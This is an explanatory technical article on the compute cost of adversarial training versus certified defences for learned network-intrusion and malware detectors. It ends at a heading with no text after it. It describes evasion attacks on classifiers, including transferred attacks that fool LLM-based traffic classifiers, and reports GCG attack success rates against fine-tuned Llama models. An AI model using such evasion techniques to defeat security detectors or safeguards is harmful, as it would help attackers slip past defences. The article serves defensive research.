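# The cost of adversarial training for large security datasets, and certified defences as an alternative

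## Evasion attacks on learned detectors, and two ways to defend against them

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alert when some of it looks like an attack. A malware detector checks files for malicious software. Many of these systems now contain a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples of harmless and malicious activity. A classifier can be very accurate on ordinary data but still fail against an opponent who adapts to it. In an evasion attack, the opponent alters an input to an already trained detector so that the detector misclassifies it, for example by labelling a malicious connection as normal or a piece of malware as harmless. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

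There are two main defences against evasion attacks. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the model as it learns and trains the model on them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter a given prediction. Both need far more computation than an ordinary detector. Adversarial training does this extra computation before deployment, while some certified defences do most of it each time they classify an input.

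### Detectors on flow features and on raw bytes

Most learned intrusion detectors classify numerical summaries of network traffic, not the packets themselves. A tool such as CICFlowMeter groups the packets of one connection into a flow and computes a row of numbers from it, such as its duration, the number of packets and bytes sent each way, and which TCP flags (the control bits that open and close a connection) appeared. CICFlowMeter produces roughly 80 such features, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025). The classifier then assigns the row a label. A small neural network multiplies the row by a matrix of learned weights, sets negative results to zero, repeats this for another layer or two and ends with one score per class. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost and LightGBM compare single features with learned thresholds and add up the results of many trees. Researchers have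 also begun to write the row out as a short text, with fields such as protocol, duration and bytes sent, and ask a large language model for the label.

Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, attacked seven language models of this last kind without querying them. Li trained a separate XGBoost model on public data, altered flows until that model misclassified them, and passed the altered flows to the language models. On the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, the language models misclassified 78% of the altered attack flows that they had classified correctly before the change, averaged over models and sizes of change. They may have assigned some of these flows to a different attack class, which would still raise an alert, so 78% probably overestimates how often an attack would go undetected.

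Malware detectors can use features that experts design, but neural networks that take the raw bytes of an executable file as input are about as accurate. Altering such a file is harder than altering a flow record. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* that changing a single byte can change what a program does or stop it from running. Attackers therefore make only edits that preserve the program's behaviour. They can add bytes in places that never execute, replace instructions with equivalent ones, or move blocks of code and fill the gaps with instructions that do nothing.

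### The perturbation set

No detector can withstand arbitrary changes, since an attacker who can change everything can submit a harmless input. The defender therefore has to specify a perturbation set S(x), which contains every altered version of the input x that the defender assumes the attacker can make.

For flows, a sensible starting point is to ask who controls each feature. Li reduced CIC-IDS-2018 to 25 features and sorted them by control. The attacker directly sets 14 of them, among them the destination port, the number of packets sent and the TCP flags. Another 7, such as the average gap between packets in both directions, respond only indirectly to what the attacker does. The last 4, which include the size of the server's replies, are out of reach. After rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, Li defines S(x) as all vectors x′ in that range with

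|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each of the 14 controllable features, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for the other 11.

The attacker's budget, ε, limits the L∞ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single feature. The other common measure is the L2 norm, or straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes one feature by 0.03 and another by 0.04, the change has an L∞ norm of 0.04 and an L2 norm of 0.05.

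An L∞ budget describes a box around the input and an L2 budget describes a ball. For the same ε, the box's corners extend further beyond the ball as the number of features grows. With 14 features and ε = 0.05, the corners lie 0.05 × √14 ≈ 0.187 from the centre, so an L2 certificate needs a radius of 0.187 to cover the whole box. An L2 radius of 0.05 covers an L∞ budget of only about 0.013. Attack studies on flows mostly state their budgets in L∞, while the most scalable certificates use L2, so comparing the two without this conversion makes a certificate look nearly four times as strong as it is in this example.

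### What a budget of 0.05 means in bytes and packets

Whether a budget of 0.05 is small depends on how the defender has rescaled the features. Under min-max scaling, which maps the smallest value in the data to 0 and the largest to 1, it means 5% of each feature's full range. The ranges below come from *UNSW NB15*, a copy of the UNSW-NB15 intrusion dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The last column describes one real attack flow from the same dataset, an exploit against a web server.

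| Feature | Range in the data | Change allowed at ε = 0.05 | Value in one attack flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent by the source | 0 to 14.4 million | 720,000 bytes | 844 bytes |
| Packets sent by the source | 0 to 10,600 | 530 packets | 10 packets |
| Duration | 0 to 8,790 s | 440 s | 0.19 s |

The attacker can add about 850 times the flow's original volume and stay within a "5%" budget, because a few enormous flows stretch the range and the typical flow occupies only a tiny part of it. A TCP flag is either 0 or 1, so the same budget allows no real change to it. Li considers budgets below 0.15 plausibly achievable through traffic shaping for most flow statistics. That may be true for an attacker who is free to pad traffic, but such a budget is hardly a small disturbance.

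Other scalings give very different results. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) takes logarithms and then divides by the standard deviation, so the budget limits the factor by which a feature can be multiplied. At ε = 0.05, the median factor across the features Zaro allows the attacker to change is 1.18. A factor of that size would add about 150 bytes and 2 packets to the flow above. Even ε = 0.2 only about doubles a typical feature.

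Scaling probably explains part of an apparent conflict between the two studies. Zaro's tree ensembles still detected 99.7% of attack flows at ε = 0.2, under a search designed for trees. Li's transferred attacks flipped 48% of the correct predictions of LightGBM, also a tree ensemble. The datasets, classes and attacks differ too, so scaling cannot explain the whole conflict, but a robustness figure has no clear meaning unless its scaling is known. The problem also appears in the certification literature. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) names standard-deviation scaling in the experimental set-up but uses min-max arithmetic in the method, and a certified radius of 0.05 converts into different numbers of bytes under the two.

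### Feature space and problem space

The discussion so far has concerned feature space, the vectors of numbers that the model receives, but attackers work in problem space, with real packets and files. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) describes the link between them as a function φ that maps an object z to its features φ(z). In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a vector x′ near the original vector x that the model misclassifies. In a problem-space attack, the attacker looks for a sequence of edits T that makes the model misclassify φ(T(z)) while the edited object T(z) still does its job.

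The function φ generally has no inverse, so a successful vector may not correspond to any object. For example, the exploit flow in the table has 844 bytes in 10 packets, and the dataset stores the mean packet size, 84 bytes, as a separate feature. An attack that raises the byte count to 2,000 but leaves the packet count and mean unchanged produces a row that no traffic could generate. Li's perturbation set allows such rows, as well as fractional packet counts, and doesn't require that the altered flow still carry out the attack.

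Including impossible vectors in a perturbation set is wasteful but safe for a defender, because a model that resists every vector in the set also resists the realistic ones. A set is dangerous when it omits a change that an attacker can make. Holding Li's 7 indirectly controllable features constant risks this error, because an attacker who delays packets changes the average gap between them.

### Adversarial training and certificates

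Adversarial training looks for model weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over x′ ∈ S(x) of L(f(x′; θ), y) ].

Here f is the detector, y the true label of x, L the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and E the average over the training data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the altered input that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the loss low even on that input. The inner problem is impractical to solve exactly for most networks, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point of S(x) and takes K small steps. At each step it computes which direction of change in each feature raises the loss, moves every feature slightly in that direction, and brings the result back into S(x) if it has left. Repeating these K steps for every training example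 is the main source of the extra computation.

Security papers sometimes use "adversarial training" for a procedure that takes less computation, which Dyrmishi and colleagues call adversarial retraining. The defender generates adversarial examples once, adds them to the training data and trains the model again. Because the defender doesn't generate new examples as the model changes, the finished model may have weaknesses that the training examples didn't cover.

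A certificate for the input x is a proof of the statement

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ ∈ S(x).

A certified defence proves that changes to an input below a certain size cannot alter the detector's decision. Defenders obtain the proof either by taking a vote of the detector's decisions on many noisy copies of the input or by computing bounds on the model's output. The largest change that the proof covers is the input's certified radius.

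Adversarial training produces a model that has withstood the attacks its developers tried. PGD finds one bad point in S(x), and a better search may find a worse one, so a measured score can only fall as attacks improve. Zaro makes the same point about the "worst-case" figures in that study, which are the worst over the attacks Zaro ran. A certificate covers every point in S(x), including those that no attack has found, so a later attack can change the prediction only by leaving the set. (Certificates from noisy copies have a small chance of error, which the defender chooses in advance.) However, a proof may fail for an input that is safe. A certificate also does not show that the prediction is correct, and it can be valid even when the detector has missed a piece of malware.

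Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the detector classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. For a given model and perturbation set, accuracy against the best possible attacker lies between certified accuracy and robust accuracy.

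In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) tested networks on UNSW-NB15. Their undefended network had a clean accuracy of 94.2% and a robust accuracy of 8.9% under PGD with ε = 0.3 standard deviations. A network hardened with an extended form of adversarial training scored 95.0% and 33.2%, so it still misclassified about two in three altered flows. The 33.2% may overstate its robustness, because ten steps of 0.01 move a feature at most 0.1 from its random starting point and leave much of the allowed perturbation set unsearched. On the other hand, the attack can change any feature, including those that a real attacker cannot.

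Li's smoothing study reports a certified accuracy of 76% at an L2 radius of 0.05 for an 8-billion-parameter language model on CIC-IDS-2018. Certified accuracy falls to 69% at 0.187, the radius that covers the L∞ box.

Neither defence addresses types of attack absent from the detector's training data. Zaro tested four detectors on altered versions of known attacks and on attack families absent from training. Detection of the altered attacks stayed at or above 90.9% for budgets up to 0.2, while average detection of the unseen families ranged from 23% to 76%.

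### How large the datasets are

The compute needed for training scales with the number of examples, and the published counts for one dataset can differ severalfold. UNSW Canberra's *The UNSW-NB15 Dataset* lists 2,540,044 records and a much smaller official split into training and test sets. Many papers use only the split. Nasir and colleagues used 82,332 records, about 3% of the total.

The number of flows in CIC-IDS-2018 depends on the tool used to group the captured packets into flows. The University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets* gives three counts from the same captures. *NetSentry* (2022), a paper on detecting large-scale attacks, reports a fourth after replacing some faulty traffic. York University's *Large-Scale Intrusion Detection Dataset (BCCC-CSE-CIC-IDS2018)* reports a fifth, with 300 features per record. For malware, Lucas and colleagues use the VTFeed corpus.

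| Dataset | Records | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, complete | 2,540,044 flows | UNSW Canberra |
| UNSW-NB15, official split | 175,341 training and 82,332 test flows | UNSW Canberra |
| CIC-IDS-2018, NetFlow versions 1, 2 and 3 | 8,392,401; 18,893,708; 20,115,529 flows | University of Queensland |
| CIC-IDS-2018, revised CICFlowMeter | 8,786,169 flows | *NetSentry* |
| CIC-IDS-2018, relabelled | 46 million flows | York University |
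| VTFeed | 278,316 files, half of them malicious | Lucas and colleagues |

Raw counts also overstate how much of the data is useful. *Network Intrusion Datasets* lists duplicated packets, wrongly constructed flows and labelling mistakes among the faults that users found in the CIC datasets. Zaro removed 18% of the flows from a corrected release of the related CIC-IDS2017 because they were duplicates or had contradictory labels.

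### An operator with 10 million flows

The following example compares the resources that the two defences need. Suppose a network operator holds 10 million labelled flows, which is within the range of the CIC-IDS-2018 counts. Each flow has 25 features, of which an attacker controls 14, as in Li's version of that dataset. Stored as 4-byte numbers, the features take up 1 gigabyte, so storage is not an obstacle. The operator scales the features to the range 0 to 1 and wants protection against changes to the 14 controllable features within an L∞ budget of 0.05, or an L2 radius of 0.187.

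Another 10 million flows arrive every day, an average of 116 per second with higher peaks. At this volume, even a small loss of clean accuracy causes many more errors. Zaro's detectors run at a false-positive rate of 1%, which would produce nearly 100,000 false alerts a day here if almost all the traffic is harmless.

The operator is considering two detectors. One is a neural network with 25 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and 2 outputs, for a total of 11,714 parameters. The other is a language model with 8 billion parameters, about 680,000 times as many, that takes each flow as text. It is appealing because it can accept records with different features without a change to its structure, though it still needs fine-tuning for each dataset.

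## Estimating the computing cost of adversarial training

The extra computation that adversarial training requires depends mainly on K, the number of attack steps for each training example. The operator can get a usable estimate before training with a short count of arithmetic operations.

### One training step

An ordinary training step begins with a forward pass, in which the network computes its prediction and the loss. A backward pass then works from the loss back to the first layer and computes gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a given number changed slightly. At each layer, it computes gradients for the inputs and for the weights. The input gradients are used to compute the previous layer's gradients, and the optimiser uses the weight gradients to update the weights. In a network with N weights, the forward pass, the input gradients and the weight gradients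 each take about 2N operations per example, one multiplication and one addition for every weight. An ordinary step therefore takes about 6N operations per example.

A PGD step needs a forward pass and the input gradients. It has no use for the weight gradients, because the weights stay fixed during the attack, so it costs 4N. After K such steps, training on the finished adversarial example costs the usual 6N. The total is (4K + 6)N, and the ratio to ordinary training is

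(4K + 6) / 6.

For K = 10, this ratio is about 7.7. Code that computes the weight gradients at every attack step and discards them uses 6N per step, which gives a ratio of K + 1, or 11. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu et al., 2019) uses this simpler count. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin et al., 2026) uses the lower count for language models. In PyTorch, turning off gradient tracking for the weights during the attack avoids the extra computation, which saves 30% at K = 10. Some defenders also train on the unaltered example, which adds 6N and raises the ratio from 7.7 to 8.7.

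Measured training times fit these counts well for large networks. Shafahi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training took 780 minutes and PGD training with K = 7 took 5,418 minutes. The ratio of 6.9 lies between the 5.7 and 8 given by the two counts. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the ratios were 2.5 for K = 2 and 6.4 for K = 7, which also lie between the two counts.

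Published overheads differ mostly because K, the number of attack steps, differs. Shafahi and colleagues give a slowdown of 3 to 30 times, depending on K. Dyrmishi and colleagues give 8 to 10 times, which is K + 1 for K between 7 and 9.

### The small network

The operator's small network has 11,714 parameters. One ordinary pass over 10 million flows takes 6 × 11,714 × 10⁷ ≈ 7 × 10¹¹ operations, and a pass with ten PGD steps takes 5.4 × 10¹². At 10¹² operations a second, a small fraction of what a modern accelerator can do, the two passes take 0.7 and 5.4 seconds. Twenty passes of adversarial training need less than two minutes of arithmetic.

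Real training runs take far longer than that. Nasir and colleagues report 1.2 minutes per pass over 65,865 flows for their undefended network and 2.8 minutes for adversarial training with ten PGD steps. The ratio is only 2.3, partly because the undefended network was larger, but mainly because arithmetic takes little of the running time at this size. A pass of the undefended network needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ operations, which take a fraction of a second. Nearly all of the 72 seconds must have gone on fixed overhead, such as loading data and starting thousands of tiny computations. Each batch of 64 flows took about 70 milliseconds.

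At the same pace, one adversarial pass over the operator's 10 million flows would take 7 hours, and a run of 20 passes nearly six days. The easiest remedy is to use larger batches. Batches of 8,192 flows would cut the number of batches by a factor of 128. If the time per batch stayed about the same, a full run would take a little over an hour, though the operator would have to tune the learning rate again. The features occupy only 1 gigabyte, so they can stay in the accelerator's memory for the whole run.

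Tuning multiplies the computing time of a single run. Trying four budgets and three learning rates with three random seeds each means 36 runs, which would take about 40 hours with large batches and seven months with small ones. Some of this work must be repeated whenever the traffic changes enough to require a new model.

### The language model

For the model with 8 billion parameters, arithmetic dominates. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

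- Every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word fragment or a few digits), at 2 operations per parameter in a forward pass. This leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the square of the text length, which is small for short texts.
- Each flow takes 500 tokens, including field names and instructions.
- Training updates all the weights and makes one pass over the data, although robust training may need more.
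- PGD takes ten steps on the embeddings, the vectors of numbers into which the model converts its tokens, and skips the weight gradients.
- One accelerator sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Ten million flows contain 5 × 10⁹ tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) = 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 6.9 days on one accelerator. Adversarial training raises the factor of 6 to 46, which gives 1.84 × 10²¹ operations, or 53 days. Eight accelerators could finish in about a week if the work divided perfectly, using the same total accelerator time. Computing time is proportional to the length of the text, so writing each flow in 150 tokens instead of 500 would cut the 53 days to 16.

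He and colleagues estimate that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against PGD on embeddings takes 184.5 × 10¹² operations for each 512-token example, close to the 184 × 10¹² per flow that the assumptions above give. The agreement is partly luck, because their method also trains on the unaltered text and updates few weights, but the order of magnitude is right.

The assumption about embeddings matters more for security than for cost. A gradient step can move a token's embedding slightly, usually to a point that corresponds to no token, but it cannot turn "844 bytes" into "850 bytes" because tokens are discrete. The operator would therefore spend 53 days making the model robust to small changes in embeddings, rather than to changes in the 14 flow features within the L∞ budget of 0.05. The hardened model may also resist altered flows, but the operator would have to test it on altered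 flows to find out.

Searching over actual tokens takes much more computation. He and colleagues estimate that R2D2, a method that builds a pool of adversarial texts and trains on them, uses 3,750 × 10¹² operations per example, about 20 times as many as the embedding method. At that rate, 10 million flows would take roughly three years on one accelerator.

Adversarial retraining would take less computation. Li's method of altering flows against an XGBoost model could supply one altered copy of each flow. Fine-tuning on both the original and altered flows takes two ordinary passes, or 14 days. The altered flows stay within the budget on real features, but they do not adapt to the language model as it learns.

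### Reusing gradients

Shafahi and colleagues designed "free" adversarial training around the fact that one backward pass can produce both kinds of gradient. The method works as follows:

1. Take a batch and add the current perturbation to it.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep both the weight gradients and the input gradients.
3. Update the weights with the first and the perturbation with the second, then clip the perturbation to the budget.
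4. Repeat on the same batch m times, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

To keep the total computation constant, the defender divides the number of passes over the data by m. On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training. Robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 46.8%, slightly higher than the 45.8% of the model trained with seven-step PGD.

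A later comparison was less favourable to free training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty fast methods with the same schedule and, on each dataset, the same network, then tested them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, free training reached 44.3% accuracy under attack and PGD training reached 50.5%. Both used weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights and uses it as the final model. PGD training without it scored 44.3%. Averaging adds about 1% to the time of PGD training, so a defender has little reason to leave it out.

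Free training saves computation only when the defender would otherwise make many passes over the data, and the operator plans a single pass for the language model. Replaying every batch eight times would take 8 × 6.9 ≈ 56 days, slightly longer than PGD with ten steps. Keeping training to 6.9 days would mean using only one flow in eight.

### Taking a single step

With K = 1, the formula gives a ratio of 10/6, or about 1.7. The single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Researchers had long dismissed it for training because the resulting models failed against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that training with FGSM works if the attack starts from a random point in the perturbation set, takes one step of 1.25ε and clips the result back into the set. Training then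 updates the weights on the clipped result.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 levels out of 255, their single-step method reached 46.1% robust accuracy in 12 minutes. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.7% in 69 minutes. The single-step method was nearly six times faster, but its robust accuracy was about 5 points lower. For the operator's language model, single-step training would take 11.6 days.

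### Hardening a model that is already trained

Adversarial fine-tuning, as Dyrmishi and colleagues define it, is ordinary training followed by a few passes on adversarial examples only. If 18 of 20 passes are ordinary and 2 use ten-step PGD, the whole run takes (18 + 2 × 7.7)/20 ≈ 1.7 times as much computation as ordinary training. An operator who already has a trained detector needs to run only the adversarial passes.

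He and colleagues did this with language models, which they first fine-tuned on clean text for tasks such as judging film reviews. They then trained the Llama model against perturbations of its hidden states, the vectors that its intermediate layers compute. This training cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find a string of tokens to append to the text, from 97% to 2%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 98% to 95%. Fine-tuning can therefore add a great deal of robustness, but nobody knows how a model of this size would compare if its developers had trained it adversarially from the start.

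Low-rank adapters reduce the computation needed for ordinary fine-tuning. The defender freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices, often less than 1% of the parameter count. This removes nearly all the weight gradients, so an ordinary step falls from 6N to 4N. The attack takes as much computation as before, because it never used those gradients and still has to run through the whole frozen model. A ten-step adversarial update therefore falls only from 46N to 44N, or 4%. Adapters mainly save memory, since the optimiser no longer stores extra numbers for every weight.

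To reduce the computation needed for the attack, He and colleagues ran it on a smaller copy of the model, without the 25% of feed-forward neurons that contributed least to the loss, and applied the resulting perturbations to the full model. They combined this with an even smaller trainable component, which adjusts the hidden states at one layer. Compared with their full hidden-state training, computation fell by 30% on average and peak memory by 57% to 74%. Robustness also fell, with GCG's success rate rising from 2% to 15% on the Llama model and from 10% to 26% on a smaller Qwen model. When they removed half the neurons, GCG succeeded 89% of the time against a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

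The table applies these counts to the operator's language model, with ten PGD steps wherever PGD appears.

| Training method, one pass over 10 million flows | Operations per parameter and token | Days on one accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6 | 6.9 |
| Single step with random start | 10 | 11.6 |
| Ordinary pass, then PGD on a tenth of the flows | 10.6 | 12.3 |
| PGD with low-rank adapters | 44 | 51 |
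| PGD, skipping weight gradients in the attack | 46 | 53 |
| Free training, 8 replays of every batch | 48 | 56 |
| PGD, computing all gradients | 66 | 76 |

### Catastrophic overfitting

In single-step training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly collapse to nearly zero while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high or rises. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. A single large step works only if the loss keeps rising in the direction of the gradient all the way to the edge of the perturbation set. A network can reduce its training loss by distorting its gradients so that the step no longer produces adversarial examples. From then on, the network effectively trains on clean data.

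Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse on CIFAR-10. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from their running average to their collapsed values. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the way, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to reverse the change. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a particular trigger, which in this case is the training perturbation.

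Training loss and clean accuracy don't reveal the collapse, so the defender has to test the model regularly during training with an attack strong enough to detect it. In Pan's runs, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% during the collapse, while ten-step PGD exposed it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a different problem, robust overfitting, in which robustness declines slowly over many passes through the training data.

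How often to check depends on the size of the dataset. Pan's steepest fall took about 75 batches, a fifth of a pass over CIFAR-10. With batches of 128, a pass over 10 million flows takes 78,125 batches, so a collapse could happen in a thousandth of a pass. A check at the end would come after the operator had used the whole computing budget. Running ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out flows after every 1,000 batches would add about 3% to the computation needed for single-step training.

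*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an earlier sign of the collapse. Before it happens, the attack lowers the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it. Single-step training already computes the loss before and after the step, so counting these examples takes almost no extra computation.

*SORA* (2026) groups the preventive methods by strategy, including random noise, adaptive step sizes and penalties added to the training loss. Random noise needs the least computation, but it has limits. Wong and colleagues' method fell to 0% robust accuracy when they raised the step size from 1.25ε to 2ε. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) doubled the budget to 16/255 and measured 22% robust accuracy for single-step training with a random start, against 31%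 for ten-step PGD training. The operator's budget of 0.05, as a share of the range, lies between 8/255 and 16/255. Flows have far fewer features than images, so the same threshold may not apply, but the budget is not obviously safe.

N-FGSM draws its noise from a box that is typically twice as wide and does not clip the result. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) report in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that this keeps working at larger perturbation budgets than the ordinary random start, though strong attacks still need an explicit penalty. They also show that certified training can prevent the collapse. GradAlign adds such a penalty when the gradients at neighbouring points differ. LIET (2025) removes label information during training. Pan and Yao's benchmark compares these methods, with the spread over three runs after the ± sign. Tiny-ImageNet is a harder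 image dataset with larger pictures.

| Method | Training time, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step with random start | 1,902 s | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 16.3 ± 0.7% |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 s | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 18.8 ± 0.1% |
| LIET | 2,605 s | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 19.9 ± 0.1% |
| GradAlign | 5,612 s | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 17.9 ± 0.2% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 s | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 19.8 ± 0.2% |

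LIET nearly matches PGD while taking 37% of the time, whereas GradAlign loses most of that time saving. The spread across runs matters as much as the average, because an operator who trains only once could get any of those results. For example, N-FGSM combined with a penalty on examples whose loss falls under attack reached 47.4% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same combination averaged 8.7% with a spread of 11.7 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed.

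Pan's own remedy repairs a collapse rather than preventing it. After each pass, the defender measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out data. If accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best value, the defender resets the weights to their running average, which changes too slowly to collapse immediately. Accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, and every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one run reset a pass too late and ended at 7.9% instead of 50.6%.

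Two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four did with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, matching PGD training in about half the time. However, Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails for plain single-step training, where the average drifts along with the weights. In one run, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out data while robustness on the test data disappeared, so the finished model still needs a separate test with stronger attacks.

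### Tree ensembles

Security teams often use tree ensembles such as XGBoost on flow features, and PGD doesn't work on them. The score stays constant until a feature crosses one of the trees' thresholds, then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow.

An attacker can instead craft examples against a neural network and hope that they transfer, or search for them directly on the ensemble. A simple search tries several values for each feature the attacker controls, keeps the change that lowers the attack score most, and repeats. Suppose the operator's ensemble has 500 trees of depth 6, so scoring a flow takes 3,000 comparisons. Trying 20 values for each of 14 features over five rounds requires 1,400 scorings, or 4.2 million comparisons per flow. At 10⁹ comparisons a second, attacking all 10 million flows would take one processor core about 12 hours,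 or 32 cores about 22 minutes. Attacks that must produce real traffic take far more computing time per example.

This kind of search can miss an evasion that needs two changes at once, neither of which helps alone. An integer-programming solver can find the smallest successful change exactly, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble. It is therefore suitable for testing a few hundred flows but not for generating millions of training examples.

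Trees also have no equivalent of updating every weight slightly after each batch, so the natural defence is adversarial retraining. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that this suits traditional models as well as neural networks. Adding one altered copy of each flow doubles the training set. Each further round of attack and retraining takes another 12 core-hours for the search, plus the time to build a new ensemble. Before doing any of this, the operator can run the search on 5,000 flows in about 20 seconds to measure how vulnerable the existing ensemble is.

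## When the training examples must be working programs or real traffic

The earlier estimates of training overhead assume that an attack can choose any vector in the perturbation set. A real attacker has to send packets that a network will carry, or deliver a program that still runs. Such examples can take thousands of times longer to generate than PGD examples, so the defender needs to know whether examples that are faster to generate would protect the detector just as well. The evidence so far differs between network flows and malware.

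### Why a changed vector may match nothing real

The function φ, which turns a file or a flow into features, generally has no inverse, and *Tarallo* (2025) reports that some feature vectors match no executable. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware evasion, points out that φ isn't differentiable either, so an attacker can't propagate the gradient of the loss back through it to learn which instruction or packet to change.

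PGD easily produces such vectors because it changes each feature without accounting for its relation to the others. *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) gives the example of a detector that uses both the shortest and the longest gap between packets. PGD can raise the shortest gap above the longest, which is impossible in real traffic. Other vectors describe traffic that could exist but that this attacker can't produce. For instance, a flow's duration and packet rate determine its number of packets, and changing both may imply fewer packets than the original flow had. An attacker who can only add packets can't produce that flow.

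Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples for botnet traffic and Windows malware satisfied known relations between the features. None of the PGD examples did. MoEvA2, a genetic search that takes the relations into account, always produced malware examples that satisfied them. But these feature vectors may still not correspond to any file, because the relations capture only part of what makes a program valid.

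### What a realistic example costs

For malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues used AIMED, a realistic attack that edits the file itself. It makes ten changes to a malicious program and runs the result in a sandbox, an isolated machine, to check that the program still works. It then extracts the features and gets the detector's prediction. A genetic algorithm uses the results to produce more variants.

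For botnet traffic, the study used FENCE, which works in feature space but preserves the relations between features. FENCE changes the feature with the largest gradient and then recomputes the features that depend on it, so adding packets also adds bytes. The study also covered text classifiers, using DeepWordBug, which misspells words, as the low-compute attack and TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, as the realistic one.

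| Detector | Attack | Realistic? | Seconds per example | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | PGD | No | 0.002 | 1 |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | No | 36 | 18,000 |
| Malware | AIMED | Yes | 45.3 | 22,650 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | No | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE | Yes | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Text | DeepWordBug | No | 0.15 | 1 |
| Text | TextFooler | Yes | 0.7 | 4.7 |

MoEvA2 takes almost as long as AIMED even though it produces no programs, so searching without gradients is slow even when no files are run in a sandbox. The attacks also differ in how much work they take to set up. Standard libraries include PGD, while MoEvA2 needs an expert to write the relations as formulas. AIMED needs a sandbox, partly to keep live malware away from the defender's machines.

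The next table applies these times to the operator's 10 million flows and to VTFeed's 222,653 training files. The calculation assumes one example per record, generated one at a time, and that 0.74% of the operator's flows are malicious, as in Neris, one of the botnet datasets in the study.

| Data and attack | All records | Malicious records only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million flows, PGD | 14 days | 2.5 hours |
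| 10 million flows, FENCE | 110 days | 20 hours |
| VTFeed training files, PGD | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| VTFeed training files, AIMED | 117 days | 58 days |

Attackers want malicious activity to look harmless and rarely want the reverse, so the defender can leave the harmless records unaltered. This reduces the operator's work by a factor of 135, but it only halves the work for VTFeed, because half of those files are malicious. The saving shrinks as the share of malicious records grows. If 10% of the operator's flows were malicious, FENCE would take 11 days instead of 20 hours.

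Adversarial training needs new examples in every pass. Twenty passes over the malicious records alone would take 16 days with FENCE and more than three years with AIMED.

A well-written attack on flows would probably take less time than these figures. Ten PGD steps on the operator's small network take about 470,000 operations, or half a microsecond at the 10¹² operations a second assumed earlier. Nearly all of the 0.12 seconds is therefore probably overhead, which larger batches would reduce, as they do in training. Larger batches should also speed up FENCE. AIMED has to run every program, so the defender can speed it up only by spreading the work over more machines.

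### Whether cheap examples can stand in

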